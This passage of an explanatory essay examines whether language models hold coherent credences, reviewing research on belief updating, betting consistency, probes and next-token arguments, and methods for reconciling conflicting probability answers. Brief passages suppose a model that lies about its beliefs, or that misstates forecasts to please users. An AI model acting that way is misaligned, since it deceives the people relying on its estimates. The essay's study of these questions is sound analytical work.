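Kim and colleagues describe the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, which it can't access immediately. That is hard to accept given the second row, where the answers without seeds settled on something much less accurate than the model's first response. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model stabilizes because it treats its own answers as a summary of its uncertainty, but that feedback loop could settle on a poor answer as easily as a good one. Five seeds restored the accuracy but gave worse calibration on these questions than asking once. Fine-tuning gave the best calibration here, but the training questions came from the same dataset. The researchers also warn that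 stable probabilities needn't be well calibrated.

### New evidence and bets

Real evidence should change a model's probabilities, unlike the model's own earlier answers. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models part of a patient's record, such as age and blood glucose, and read off each model's probability that the patient had diabetes. They then revealed the remaining measurements and read off the probability again. They also had each model estimate how likely those measurements were with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second probability should have been.

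The average squared difference between the actual and calculated answers was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and about 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These correspond to typical gaps of about 24 and 50 percentage points. The abstract gives an average difference of up to 30%, perhaps because a plain average gives large gaps less weight. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer also predicted the diagnosis worse than the first, even though the model had more information by then.

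The comparison depends on four numbers from the model, and estimating how likely a set of blood measurements is may be harder than judging whether someone has diabetes. So the calculated answer could be wrong as well as the direct one. But errors in the calculated answer can't explain why extra measurements made the direct answers less accurate. The method of reading out the direct answers might explain it, because Pal and colleagues used the probabilities of the single tokens "T" and "F" after finding that the models often refused to state a number.

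Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, finding that among models that had only been pretrained, larger ones updated more consistently. However, they measured consistency as the correlation between the actual and correct updates, which can be high even if every update is far too small. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used a similar measure in repeated games and found that consistency declined as the interaction went on, both in what the models stated and in their internal activations.

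Pal and colleagues also tested whether models bet in line with their probabilities. They elicited forecasts for 366 questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site, then showed each model the market's probability and asked it to bet part of $100. A model with a forecast of 0.554 should bet on "yes" when the market's probability is 0.454, and it should stake $18.30 to maximize the expected logarithm of its wealth. The models bet on the side their own forecasts favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against their own forecasts in a majority of cases.

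The models mostly understood the task. When the question was about a fair coin and the market gave heads a probability of 0.25 or 0.75, every model except Gemma 2 9B always bet on the right side. Their choices on the Metaculus questions were also stable, with a correlation of about 85–90% between two versions of the betting instructions.

That stability suggests that the bets followed some estimate other than the one the researchers had recorded. In the betting prompt, the researchers told the model to form its own probability first and allowed it to reason, so it may have produced a new number in the new context. Seeing the market's probability could also have shifted its estimate. Moving part of the way towards the market would reduce the bet but leave it on the same side, so that alone doesn't explain the reversals. The mismatch may be a conflict between two forecasts, like the conflicts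 that rewording produces, rather than between a belief and an action.

In a last test, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether they changed them. A consistent model should keep its high-confidence answers more often than its low-confidence ones. On a set of short factual questions, Llama did this fairly well when they measured confidence by counting repeated answers, with a rank correlation of 0.64. When they used token probabilities instead, the correlation for the same model and questions was −0.89, so Llama seemed to change its high-confidence answers more often.

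These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer work is more encouraging. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that stated probabilities were relatively good measures of the beliefs that best predicted a model's decisions, especially for highly capable ones. Those decisions all concerned a single yes-or-no fact. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) adds that such a match doesn't require coherence, so a model could act on exactly the numbers it states even when they conflict.

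## Deciding whether the model has one best estimate

Suppose a model puts the probability of a rate cut at 0.62 in one session and the probability of no cut at 0.48 in another, which implies 0.52 for a cut. Asking for the model's honest estimate assumes that it has one. If it does, the problem is to recover that estimate from the conflicting answers. Otherwise, more careful questioning won't find one, and an honest report would have to be something other than a single number.

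### Five ways to understand the two answers

| What lies behind the answers | If we repeat the question exactly | If we reword it | Honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credence, reported with noise | Answers may scatter around one number | Answers average out to the same number | That number, perhaps 0.57 |
| A different credence in each context | Answers stay nearly the same | Differences remain after averaging | 0.62 or 0.52, together with its context |
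| A credal set | Answers stay within a range | Answers stay within the same range | The range, perhaps 0.52 to 0.62 |
| No credence, only outputs | Answers follow the output probabilities | Answers change with the text of the prompt | None |
| No estimate until a procedure constructs one | Answers are similar if the procedure is the same | Answers depend on the procedure used | The number and the procedure |

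The simplest possibility is that the model has one credence and reports it imperfectly. Potash's measurements give a rough idea of how often noise alone would produce a gap like the one between 0.62 and 0.52, though he compared direct answers with component answers instead of with complements. The gap is 0.41 on his log-odds scale. If the noise is normally distributed, Claude Opus 5.5's rewording noise of 0.34 would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five, and GPT-6.1 Sol's noise of 0.16 would do so about one time in a hundred. A single credence fits Opus's results well, since its estimated persistent incoherence was zero. It fits those of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 less well, because their conflicts remained after averaging.

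Even a persistent conflict doesn't rule out a single credence, because the model could report it with a bias. Suppose its credence in a cut is 0.57, and it adds 0.05 to the probability of whatever outcome the question mentions. It will report 0.62 for a cut and 0.48 for no cut every time, which sum to 1.10. Most of the models that Cho and Koshiyama tested also gave opposite outcomes probabilities that summed to more than 1 on average.

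Alternatively, the model may have had a credence of 0.62 in the first session and 0.52 in the second. Each report would then be honest, but only about the model's credence in that session. In this case, the model's answers within one session should be coherent, even if they conflict with its answers in other sessions. GPT-OSS-120B comes close to this pattern, since its answers rarely varied when the wording stayed the same and were almost perfectly coherent within one session.

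A vague belief could also produce the conflict. If the model's credal set for a cut runs from 0.52 to 0.62, its range for no cut runs from 0.38 to 0.48. A model that always reported the top of its range would answer 0.62 and 0.48, which add up to more than 1. If it always reported the bottom, it would answer 0.52 and 0.38, which add up to less than 1, as the answers of the two Claude models did in Cho and Koshiyama's test. Unlike a fixed habit of adding 0.05, vagueness would also explain why the errors disappeared when a scenario stated the probability, since a stated probability leaves nothing to be vague about. But a model can copy a number from its prompt without believing anything, so this is weak evidence for credal sets. If the model does have a credal set, the honest report would be its range, which ordinary scoring rules can't reward.

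The model may also have no credence about interest rates. It may write "62%" after one question and "48%" after the other because those are likely continuations of the text, as they would be for Dragonevskiy's perfect imitator. Any detail of the prompt that changes the likely continuation could then change the number. The irrelevant remarks that disturbed GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts fit this account, although stray numbers influence people's estimates too. If the model has no credence, neither 0.62 nor 0.52 could be honest or dishonest, though either could still be a useful forecast.

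Finally, the model may have relevant information but no estimate until it follows some procedure. Most people don't know how many windows their home has until they picture walking through it and count. A model might arrive at a probability only by comparing past rate decisions, or by imagining how the next meeting could go. Different procedures could give different numbers, none of which the model held beforehand. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts also fit this explanation, since they were more coherent when the prompt supplied past frequencies than when the model had to work them out and adjust them. An honest report would state both the number and the procedure, and the person asking would have to choose between procedures using something like their record of accuracy.

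A model might have one best estimate on some subjects but not on others. For example, it might have a settled credence about the capital of France but not about the central bank.

### Whether models have credences at all

Keeling and Street argue that when researchers write that a model is 75% confident of something, they generally mean it literally. The researchers attribute confidence in claims about films and other things outside the text, so they can't just be describing token probabilities. Many of them say they want models to report their own confidence honestly, so they aren't only extracting useful numbers. They also seem to mean the same kind of mental state that people have. If models have no such states, all these attributions are false.

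The best argument that models have credences is that credences would explain what models can do. Some models can move through a simulated environment using text commands and then describe its layout. They might do this by having degrees of confidence about where things are, but as Keeling and Street point out, they might instead rely on statistical patterns in language that are good enough for the task.

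Probes provide some further evidence, because they can use a model's activations to predict better than chance whether a sentence is true. This shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not that the model believes anything. A probe could also succeed if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth. Even if the activations do encode beliefs, these might be all-or-nothing instead of coming in degrees. Keeling and Street therefore claim only that it is plausible that models have credences.

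The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are less cautious. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes their argument, which starts from our ordinary practice of saying that models answer questions. They argue that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies us in saying that a model answers also justifies us in saying that it believes. Even if they are right, the argument doesn't settle whether the belief behind the model's two answers is 0.62, 0.52 or something else.

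Keeling and Street also doubt that existing methods would measure credences correctly if models had them. One of their arguments concerns temperature. Before choosing a token, a model computes a score x for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities, using the temperature T:

pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T)

Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only possible replies to a question about a rate cut, and the model answers "yes" with probability 0.62 at temperature 1. That probability rises to 0.73 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.56 at temperature 2. A researcher who measured confidence by counting answers would get three different results from the same model. But a credence should depend on the model, not on the temperature the user chooses.

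The sampling method can distort the count further. Top-p, a common method, samples only from the smallest group of likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, "yes" passes the threshold by itself, so the model answers "yes" every time.

One reply is that a temperature of 1 isn't arbitrary, because developers typically use it in training. Keeling and Street accept that researchers can avoid the distortion by using this temperature and sampling from all the tokens, but they see no mechanism that would make the frequency of an answer match the model's confidence in it. A person who is 62% sure of a rate cut will probably say "yes" every time they have to answer yes or no. Keeping the temperature fixed also doesn't resolve our conflict, since both answers could come from the same setting.

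### Defining credence by the next token

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, connect output probabilities to credences by definition. They consider the prompt "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all replies that agree, such as "yes" and "indeed", to get as(p). They do the same for replies that disagree, to get ds(p). The model's credence in p is then:

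cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If a model assigns a probability of 0.31 to agreeing that the bank will cut rates and 0.19 to disagreeing, its credence in a cut is 0.31/(0.31 + 0.19) = 0.62. This formula leaves out the other half of the probability, which goes to replies that do neither, such as a statement that an AI can't predict interest rates.

Keeling and Street consider almost the same formula and reject it because it ignores replies like "probably" and "unlikely", which also express an attitude to the claim. They see no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "yes" with a 12% chance of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues exclude such replies deliberately. A model should say "I am certain" only when its credence is high, and we can't check whether it follows this norm if we used such replies to calculate the credence.

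This seems a good reason to leave hedges out, but Keeling and Street also object that the output probabilities can change when we replace "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" with "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", and that nothing makes one wording the right one. Hofweber and colleagues' definition gives a single number for each claim only because it fixes the question's wording, so in practice it is much like a procedure for constructing an estimate.

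Their definition also doesn't require credences to be coherent. If our two numbers came from their formula, the model would have a credence of 0.62 in a cut and 0.48 in no cut. That would count against the model's rationality, but it wouldn't be a reason to doubt that the model has those credences. The honest answer to a question about a cut would be 0.62.

The definition covers only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, which is its main drawback for anyone interested in honesty. It takes the credence from the model's answers, so if a model consistently lied about interest rates, the formula would assign it a high credence in its own lies. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't work for models that can lie.

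Hofweber and colleagues don't think that every language model has beliefs. A false belief is defective, but falsely imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant is not. When a model is trained only on text, its internal states serve to predict text, so a false representation that improves prediction isn't defective. Developers can change this purpose by rewarding truthful answers, although Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward what they themselves believe to be true. On their view, coherence is required only when truth is the aim, because the world is consistent, unlike the training text. So incoherent credences of 0.62 and 0.48 could be faultless in a model that has only been pretrained but irrational in a chat assistant.

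This makes a chat assistant's incoherence hard to interpret, because it could come from a failure of rationality or from successful learning of inconsistent text. To separate the two, Hofweber and colleagues propose pretraining models on text whose consistency the researchers control. In related experiments, the model's probabilities were more incoherent when its training data was more incoherent, which they count largely in favour of rationality. But a model that only imitated its training text would show the same pattern.

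### Looking for beliefs inside the model

To find out what people really think, a researcher can offer them bets or pay them according to a scoring rule. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and alter everything inside a model, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for beliefs in the activations, and they give four criteria for recognizing one:

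- Accuracy: the representation is mostly right on subjects where the model should know the truth.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys logic and the probability axioms, and it stays the same when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it when deciding what to write.

Representations can meet each criterion to different degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein think that talking about a model's beliefs won't be very useful if researchers find no representation that meets the criteria reasonably well.

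None of the criteria is enough by itself. On a list of settled facts, a probe that detects what most Westerners believe will give the same results as one that detects truth. When Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained for accuracy, adding sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" reduced the probes' accuracy on common facts from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The drop occurred even when the probes had received some training on other negated sentences. We couldn't use a probe with this weakness to determine whether our model's answers about a cut and no cut came from one belief.

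To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers can alter the representation and see what the model does. Suppose someone who wants to save money is choosing between record players that cost $50 and $75. If researchers push the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards false, and the model then recommends the $75 player as the cheaper one, the model was probably relying on that representation.

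Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested for all four properties. They applied simple probes to the activations passing between a model's layers and to single attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and altering activations along the directions the probes found reliably changed the models' behaviour. Probes trained on varied data also found directions that worked across subjects. But coherence, the property that matters most for our two answers, was only moderate. These results support the view that models have something like beliefs more than the view that a single belief produces the answers to every version of a question.

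A representation of truth also may not be a degree of belief. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) provides evidence of graded states. The researchers gave ordinary language models long sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process whose unseen state changes at random and affects which symbol comes next. An ideal observer would track the probability of each hidden state. After at least 15,000 tokens, the researchers could read these probabilities from the models' activations with linear probes, which they trained on 1,000 positions and tested on 4,000 others. They also checked whether the activations contained more information than predicting the next symbol requires.

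This looks more like a set of credences than a "true" or "false" label does. But the researchers fitted a new probe to every sequence, so the result only concerns credences within one context. It doesn't show that a model keeps the same credence, or even represents it the same way, across contexts.

### Whether a next-word predictor must be incoherent

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that next-word predictors can't give coherent probabilities even if their internal states are coherent. Suppose a model is unsure which of three forecasts for the central bank is right, and gives the first a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.3 each.

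| | Small cut | Large cut | Any cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast (weight 0.4) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Second forecast (weight 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Third forecast (weight 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Most likely reply | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Weighted average | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.46 |

Each forecast is coherent, and the model's token probabilities match the weights. When someone asks about a small cut, "30%" has a probability of 0.4, more than any other reply. For a large cut, "40%" wins in the same way. But for any cut, two forecasts agree on 30%, so that reply has a probability of 0.6. A model that always gives its most likely reply will say 30%, 40% and 30%, although the first two should add up to the third. A bookmaker can sell it tickets on a small cut and a large cut for $30 and $40, buy a ticket on any cut from it for $30, and keep $40 whatever the bank does. (Each ticket pays $100.)

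A person with the same uncertainty would average the forecasts and answer 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent. Goldstein concludes that predicting which probability statement will come next is a different task from judging how probable something is.

The argument rests on two assumptions. The token probabilities must be semantically coherent, so that they fit together as the meanings of the sentences require. The model must also be uncertain enough about the right probability. If the first forecast had a weight above 0.5, the most likely reply would always come from it, and the answers would be coherent.

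If a model's token probabilities are semantically coherent, Goldstein's mechanism can't produce a lasting conflict between its estimates for an event and its complement. The model must be exactly as likely to answer "62%" when asked about a cut as "38%" when asked about no cut. If it always gives its most likely reply, its two answers will therefore add up to 100%. Sampled answers may conflict, but the averages for the two questions will still add up to 100%.

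The averages didn't add up to 100% for any of Cho and Koshiyama's 16 models, so those models seem to violate the assumption of semantic coherence. This doesn't refute Goldstein, who says that anyone who rejects the assumption should read his result as conditional on it. But the violation means that the conflicts in these experiments have some other source.

Developers train most chat models further by reinforcement, adjusting them to produce outputs that earn a higher reward. In a footnote, Goldstein calls such training irrelevant to his argument. He is right about the arithmetic, which applies to any system that meets the two assumptions, regardless of its training. But he expects enough uncertainty mainly because models learn to predict varied text, and a good predictor spreads its probability over many continuations. He adds that pretraining usually penalizes extreme predictions.

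Reinforcement can create a different incentive. Suppose developers reward the model in the table according to the Brier score of its stated probability. Its most likely forecast gives a small cut a 30% chance, but the average over its forecasts is 21%. Saying 30% has an expected penalty of 0.174 and saying 21% has one of 0.166, so the model does better by reporting the average. The average is also the best reply to the other two questions, and the three averages are coherent. The model would do best by putting all of its probability on the best reply, which would violate Goldstein's second assumption. A model that reasons in writing could list the forecasts and average them before answering.

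Whether reinforcement has this effect depends on the reward and on how well the training works. Rewarding answers that users like gives a model no particular reason to average forecasts. But Goldstein's argument doesn't show that a reinforcement-trained model must be incoherent. Millière and Buckner warn against a related mistake they call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that a model does nothing but predict tokens because its developers pretrained it to do that.

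Goldstein also argues that token probabilities don't play the role of beliefs. People act on their beliefs and desires together, whereas a next-word predictor produces an output because it is likely. This contrast is less clear after reinforcement, which makes outputs more likely when they have served some goal. Goldstein accepts that a model could develop something like beliefs and desires that control its token probabilities. He replies that its outputs would still be too incoherent for rational action, which depends on his first argument.

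### People are incoherent too

People have beliefs even though they are sometimes incoherent, so incoherence alone doesn't rule out belief. Goldstein suggests that a model might count as a believer in the ordinary sense if it behaves coherently as often as people do. By that standard, GPT-5 did well in Imannezhad and colleagues' experiment. It broke the rule for "and" about a third as often as people did, although it could see some of its earlier answers.

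Goldstein thinks the type of failure matters as well as the rate. Psychologists can explain many human errors as the effect of particular biases on a mind that otherwise acts on its beliefs and desires. He thinks a better explanation for a next-word predictor's errors is that it follows its token probabilities. But we would still need to explain why the token probabilities favour "62%" over "20%", and a belief about the bank might be part of that explanation.

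Some philosophers think a person's beliefs can be divided into fragments that guide behaviour in different situations. David Lewis recalled once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Each belief was useful on some occasions, and he hadn't put them together. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe such a person by listing which information is available for which task. For example, someone may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt" but agree at once that "dreamt" is one.

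On this view, our model could really believe 0.62 for one purpose and 0.52 for another. But a person's fragments usually last. Lewis would have relied on the same mistaken belief about the railway many times, and noticing the conflict could correct it permanently. A model that resolves a conflict in one chat will normally start the next chat with the same conflict. And if every new wording reveals another fragment, calling the fragments beliefs no longer helps us predict what the model will do.

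Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), ask whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They find strong evidence that models represent the world, but they leave open whether models' dispositions to act are stable enough. They consider the sensitivity of outputs to small changes in a prompt potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have minds in this sense.

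One of the two suggested replies is that each session may create a separate agent with its own beliefs, so that the agent that plays chess with you isn't the one that wrote you a poem yesterday. Then 0.62 and 0.52 would be the honest reports of two different agents. This reply is more convincing for chess and poetry than for two questions about the same rate cut, because the two rate-cut sessions have the same task and information.

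The model may have stable beliefs but not always state them, because it also has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user. In that case, at least one of the model's conflicting answers could be a lie. Andrews and Sarkar's results give this explanation some support, since remarks expressing a user's optimism or gut feeling disturbed the forecasts most. But most of the other remarks they tried also made the answers less coherent, and it is hard to see how changing a forecast would please a user who, for example, had just mentioned having had coffee.

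### Observations that would favour one answer

Averaging over many wordings is the easiest test, as long as they include negated questions and several formats. If the two estimates of a rate cut both approach 0.57, the model probably has one credence and gives noisy answers. If they settle at 0.62 and 0.52, it may have two credences, or one credence and biased answers. Researchers could distinguish these by checking whether the same correction works on many unrelated questions. Potash's results are evidence against a simple bias, at least on his items, because the gaps went in both directions.

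Researchers could also look for an internal representation of how likely a cut is and increase it while the model answers each question. If the answer for a cut rises from 0.62 to 0.72 and the answer for no cut falls from 0.48 to 0.38, a single internal state probably drives both. If each wording needs a different intervention, the model more likely has separate credences. If no intervention works beyond the exact prompt it was developed on, that supports the view that the model has only outputs and no underlying credence, although better tools might still find one.

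A credal set should affect what a forecaster chooses as well as what it says. Suppose a ticket pays €1 if there is a cut. A forecaster whose credence in a cut is exactly 0.57 will buy the ticket at any price below 57 cents and sell it at any price above that. If its credal set runs from 0.52 to 0.62, it may refuse to buy or sell at any price between 52 and 62 cents. A language model's bets would have to be hypothetical, but it should still refuse roughly the same range of prices under every wording. If the range changes whenever the wording does, the model has no settled range or single best estimate.

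It is hardest to tell whether the model already has a credence or constructs an estimate on request. Researchers could show the model both of its answers, in many new sessions and in both orders, and ask for one revised estimate each time. If the revision stays close to whichever answer came first, the elicitation procedure largely determines the number. If the revisions are all 0.57, the model may already have had that credence, or it may have applied the same method to the same information each time.

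A better test would use tasks that don't ask for a probability, such as advising borrowers whether to fix their mortgage rate now or wait for a cut. The researchers could vary how much each borrower would gain or lose by waiting, and use the point where the model's advice changes to calculate the probability of a cut that the advice implies. If that probability is about 0.57 for many kinds of borrower, in sessions where nobody has asked for a forecast and the model hasn't written one in its reasoning, the model probably had a credence before anyone asked for it.

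## Combining conflicting answers into one reported estimate

Most people who ask a model about a rate cut can't run those experiments. They have two answers, 0.62 for a cut and 0.48 for no cut, and need one estimate to act on. A reasonable procedure is to average the answers over many wordings, ask about related events together, project any answers that still conflict onto coherent probabilities, and report the result with its spread. Each step addresses a different kind of conflict, but none can correct an error that all the answers share.

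### Averaging over wordings

Averaging a model's answers to several wordings of the same question reduces the error caused by the wording. If the errors are independent, averaging over sixteen wordings cuts the typical error to a quarter of what it is for one. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, pointed out that independent answers are hard to get from people, who remember what they said last time. A model doesn't have this problem if each wording is given to it in a fresh session.

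Averaging doesn't remove persistent incoherence. In *Latent Coherence*, persistent incoherence made up 44% of the variance in DeepSeek V4-Pro's gaps. The model was almost perfectly coherent on most items and consistently incoherent on a few.

We should average negated wordings separately from positive ones. Suppose ten positive wordings average 0.62 and a single negated wording implies 0.52. The average of all eleven is 0.61, which is close to the positive average only because we asked more positive questions. If we average each kind first and then average the two results, we get 0.57. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* makes a similar point about panels of experts. A meteorologist who gives clouds a 70% chance has already implied a 30% chance of sun, and shouldn't gain influence over the panel's forecast by stating that number too.

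The average of several probabilities depends on whether you average them directly or as log-odds. If three wordings of one question get answers of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the ordinary average is 0.30, but averaging their log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.27.

### Asking about related events together

Asking for all the probabilities in one session removed nearly all of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence in Andrews and Sarkar's test. For the central bank, we could ask for the probabilities of a small cut, a large cut and no cut in a single prompt. However, the answers may depend on the order in which we list the events, so it is worth repeating the question with different orders and averaging the results.

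This average should use probabilities rather than log-odds. The set of coherent answers is convex, so an ordinary average of coherent answers is always coherent, but an average of their log-odds may not be. Suppose one session gives three rival candidates 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The ordinary averages are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, which add up to 1. The log-odds averages are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 0.9.

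Related questions can also make an estimate more precise, as an example from Lindley and colleagues shows. Someone gives a major energy crisis in the next decade a probability of 0.7. They also give it 0.5 if there is a breakthrough in solar power and 0.8 if there isn't, and everyone agrees that the chance of a breakthrough is 0.5. The two conditional answers imply 0.65. Because this figure averages two answers, it has half the variance of the direct answer and gets twice the weight:

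(0.7 + 2 × 0.65) / 3 = 0.67

If the errors in the three answers are independent, the combined estimate has a third of the direct answer's variance. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is still 0.67, but it has two-thirds of the direct answer's variance. A model's answers about one subject probably share many errors, so treating them as independent will make the reported spread too narrow.

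This gain in precision depends on asking the questions in separate sessions, because answers that a model has adjusted to match its earlier ones add no information.

### Projecting what still conflicts

If the averages are still 0.62 for a cut and 0.48 for no cut, there are three simple ways to make them add up to 1:

- **Equal adjustment** moves both answers by the same amount. They exceed 1 by 0.10, so each falls by 0.05.
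- **Rescaling** divides both answers by their sum, which gives 0.62/1.10 for a cut.
- **Log-odds averaging** takes the direct answer of 0.62 and the implied answer of 0.52, averages their log-odds and converts the result back.

The table compares these results with those for a less likely cut, where the model gives a cut 0.05 and no cut 0.85.

| Estimate for a cut | Answers 0.62 and 0.48 | Answers 0.05 and 0.85 |
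|---|---|---|
| Equal adjustment | 0.570 | 0.100 |
| Rescaling | 0.564 | 0.056 |
| Log-odds averaging | 0.571 | 0.088 |

The sums of both pairs differ from 1 by 0.10. The two rules give nearly the same probability for the likelier cut, but for the unlikely one, equal adjustment gives almost twice the probability that rescaling does. Rescaling divides the missing 0.10 in proportion to the answers, so nearly all of it goes to "no cut". Equal adjustment adds half of it to the probability of a cut, which doubles that estimate.

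The same thing happens with people. One subject in a study by Lindley and colleagues estimated the probabilities of five kinds of cause for his own death, and they added up to only 0.83. Adding the same amount to each estimate to bring the total to 1 raised his probability of an unnatural death from 0.08 to 0.114, while a log-odds method raised it to only about 0.09.

Each rule minimizes a different measure of distance. Equal adjustment minimizes squared distance, as in the geometric proof of the dominance theorem. Log-odds averaging minimizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single event with probability p and a reported answer q is:

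f(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the extra log-score penalty that a forecaster should expect for reporting q when the probability is p. An answer of 0.48 for no cut has the same divergence as an answer of 0.52 for a cut, so we look for the p that minimizes f(p, 0.62) + f(p, 0.52). If L(x) is the log-odds of x, the slope of that sum is zero when:

2L(p) = L(0.62) + L(0.52)

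So the log-odds of the best p is the average of the other two log-odds. We get rescaling if we delete the second half of f for both events, which means ignoring how surprising it would be for each event not to happen.

*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* recommends KL projection to a forecaster who has to submit several predictions and expects a log score. For combining independent sources that each have their own evidence, it recommends swapping p and q in the formula. With one claim and its denial, the swapped version gives the same result as equal adjustment. With more outcomes, the methods can differ a lot. The table shows what happens when exactly one of three outcomes must occur and the answers are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.99. (Some rows don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.)

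| Method | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| KL divergence | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| KL divergence, p and q swapped | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Squared distance | 0 | 0.305 | 0.695 |
| Rescaling | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

KL projection gives answers near 0 or 1 a lot of influence, so a single overconfident answer can overwhelm the others. This is a risk with language models because their token probabilities are often near 0 or 1. The drawback of squared distance is that it gives the first outcome a probability of 0, although the model gave it 10%.

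The paper also describes the shape of the coherent set when the events overlap. It is a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Suppose we ask for the probabilities of a rate cut, a recession and both together, and plot the three answers as a point in space. The four possible outcomes are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and the coherent points fill the tetrahedron that has these as its corners. Each of its four faces corresponds to a rule:

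- The probability of both can't be negative.
- It can't be higher than the probability of a cut.
- It can't be higher than the probability of a recession.
- The probabilities of a cut and a recession, minus the probability of both, can't come to more than 1.

Suppose a model gives a cut a probability of 0.6, a recession 0.7 and both together 0.2. These answers are incoherent only because they imply a probability of 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.1 that at least one happens. The nearest coherent estimates by squared distance are about 0.567, 0.667 and 0.233. This adjustment lowers the estimate for a cut by about 0.033, even though the mistake may have been in the answer about a recession.

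If we trust some answers more than others, we can give them more weight when we measure the distance. Lindley and colleagues asked a subject for a range around each of his probabilities and gave more weight to those with narrow ranges. With a model, we could use the variation across wordings instead. If the direct answers about a cut vary half as much as the negated ones, their variance is a quarter as large, so they get four times the weight:

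(4 × 0.62 + 0.52) / 5 = 0.60

But stable answers aren't necessarily accurate, so accuracy on past questions is a better basis for weights. That accuracy has to be measured on the same model, since Potash found that the direct answer was more accurate for some models and the decomposition for others.

### A hidden belief or a piece of evidence

Lindley and colleagues describe two ways to interpret the estimate produced by reconciling incoherent answers. In the internal approach, the person is assumed to have coherent probabilities but to report them with error, and the aim is to estimate those probabilities, much as a surveyor estimates the dimensions of a field from measurements that don't quite agree. In the external approach, an observer uses the person's answers as evidence about the world to update the observer's own probabilities.

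The two approaches can give quite different numbers. Suppose someone gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its complement 0.3, which implies 0.7 for the event. The log-odds are 0.41 for the direct answer and 0.85 for the implied one. In the internal approach, if the errors are independent and equally large, the best estimate of the person's belief is close to the average log-odds of 0.63, which is a probability of 0.65.

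Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.5 for the event and knows this person's track record. Before events that happened, the person's log-odds averaged 1, a probability of 0.73. Before events that didn't happen, they averaged −1, a probability of 0.27. In both cases the standard deviation was 1. With this record, the person is about 3.4 times as likely to give answers like these when the event will happen as when it won't. The observer's probability should therefore be 3.4/4.4, or 0.77.

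If the person's past beliefs had varied twice as much, the same answers would be weaker evidence, and the observer's probability would be only 0.58. At the other extreme, Lindley and colleagues imagine a weather forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.6 before every wet day and 0.4 before every dry one. Anyone who knows this can be sure of rain when the forecast is 0.6.

The 0.65 is an estimate of what the person believes, while 0.77 and 0.58 are what different observers should believe. Only 0.65 could be the person's honest report. For a language model, the internal approach makes sense only if there is a coherent credence behind the answers. Otherwise, we can still calculate 0.65, but it doesn't estimate any belief. The external approach requires only a record of the model's answers to similar questions whose outcomes we know, whether or not the model believes anything.

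Someone deciding whether to fix their mortgage rate should therefore prefer the external number if a good record exists. But an app that labeled that number "what the model thinks" would misreport the model.

### What repair does to accuracy

The dominance theorem guarantees that the right projection improves the total score over all the related questions, but not the score on any particular question, because changing a single probability always makes its score worse under one of the two outcomes. The table shows the Brier scores when the bank doesn't cut rates and equal adjustment has changed 0.05 and 0.85 to 0.10 and 0.90.

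| Question | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Will the bank cut? | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| Will it not cut? | 0.0225 | 0.0100 |
| Total | 0.0250 | 0.0200 |

The repair improves the total but gives a worse answer to someone who asked only about a cut. The model's two answers imply probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 for a cut, and the repair guarantees only that reporting 0.10 is better than picking one of them at random. The more accurate of the two may still be better than 0.10, but we usually can't tell in advance which one that is.

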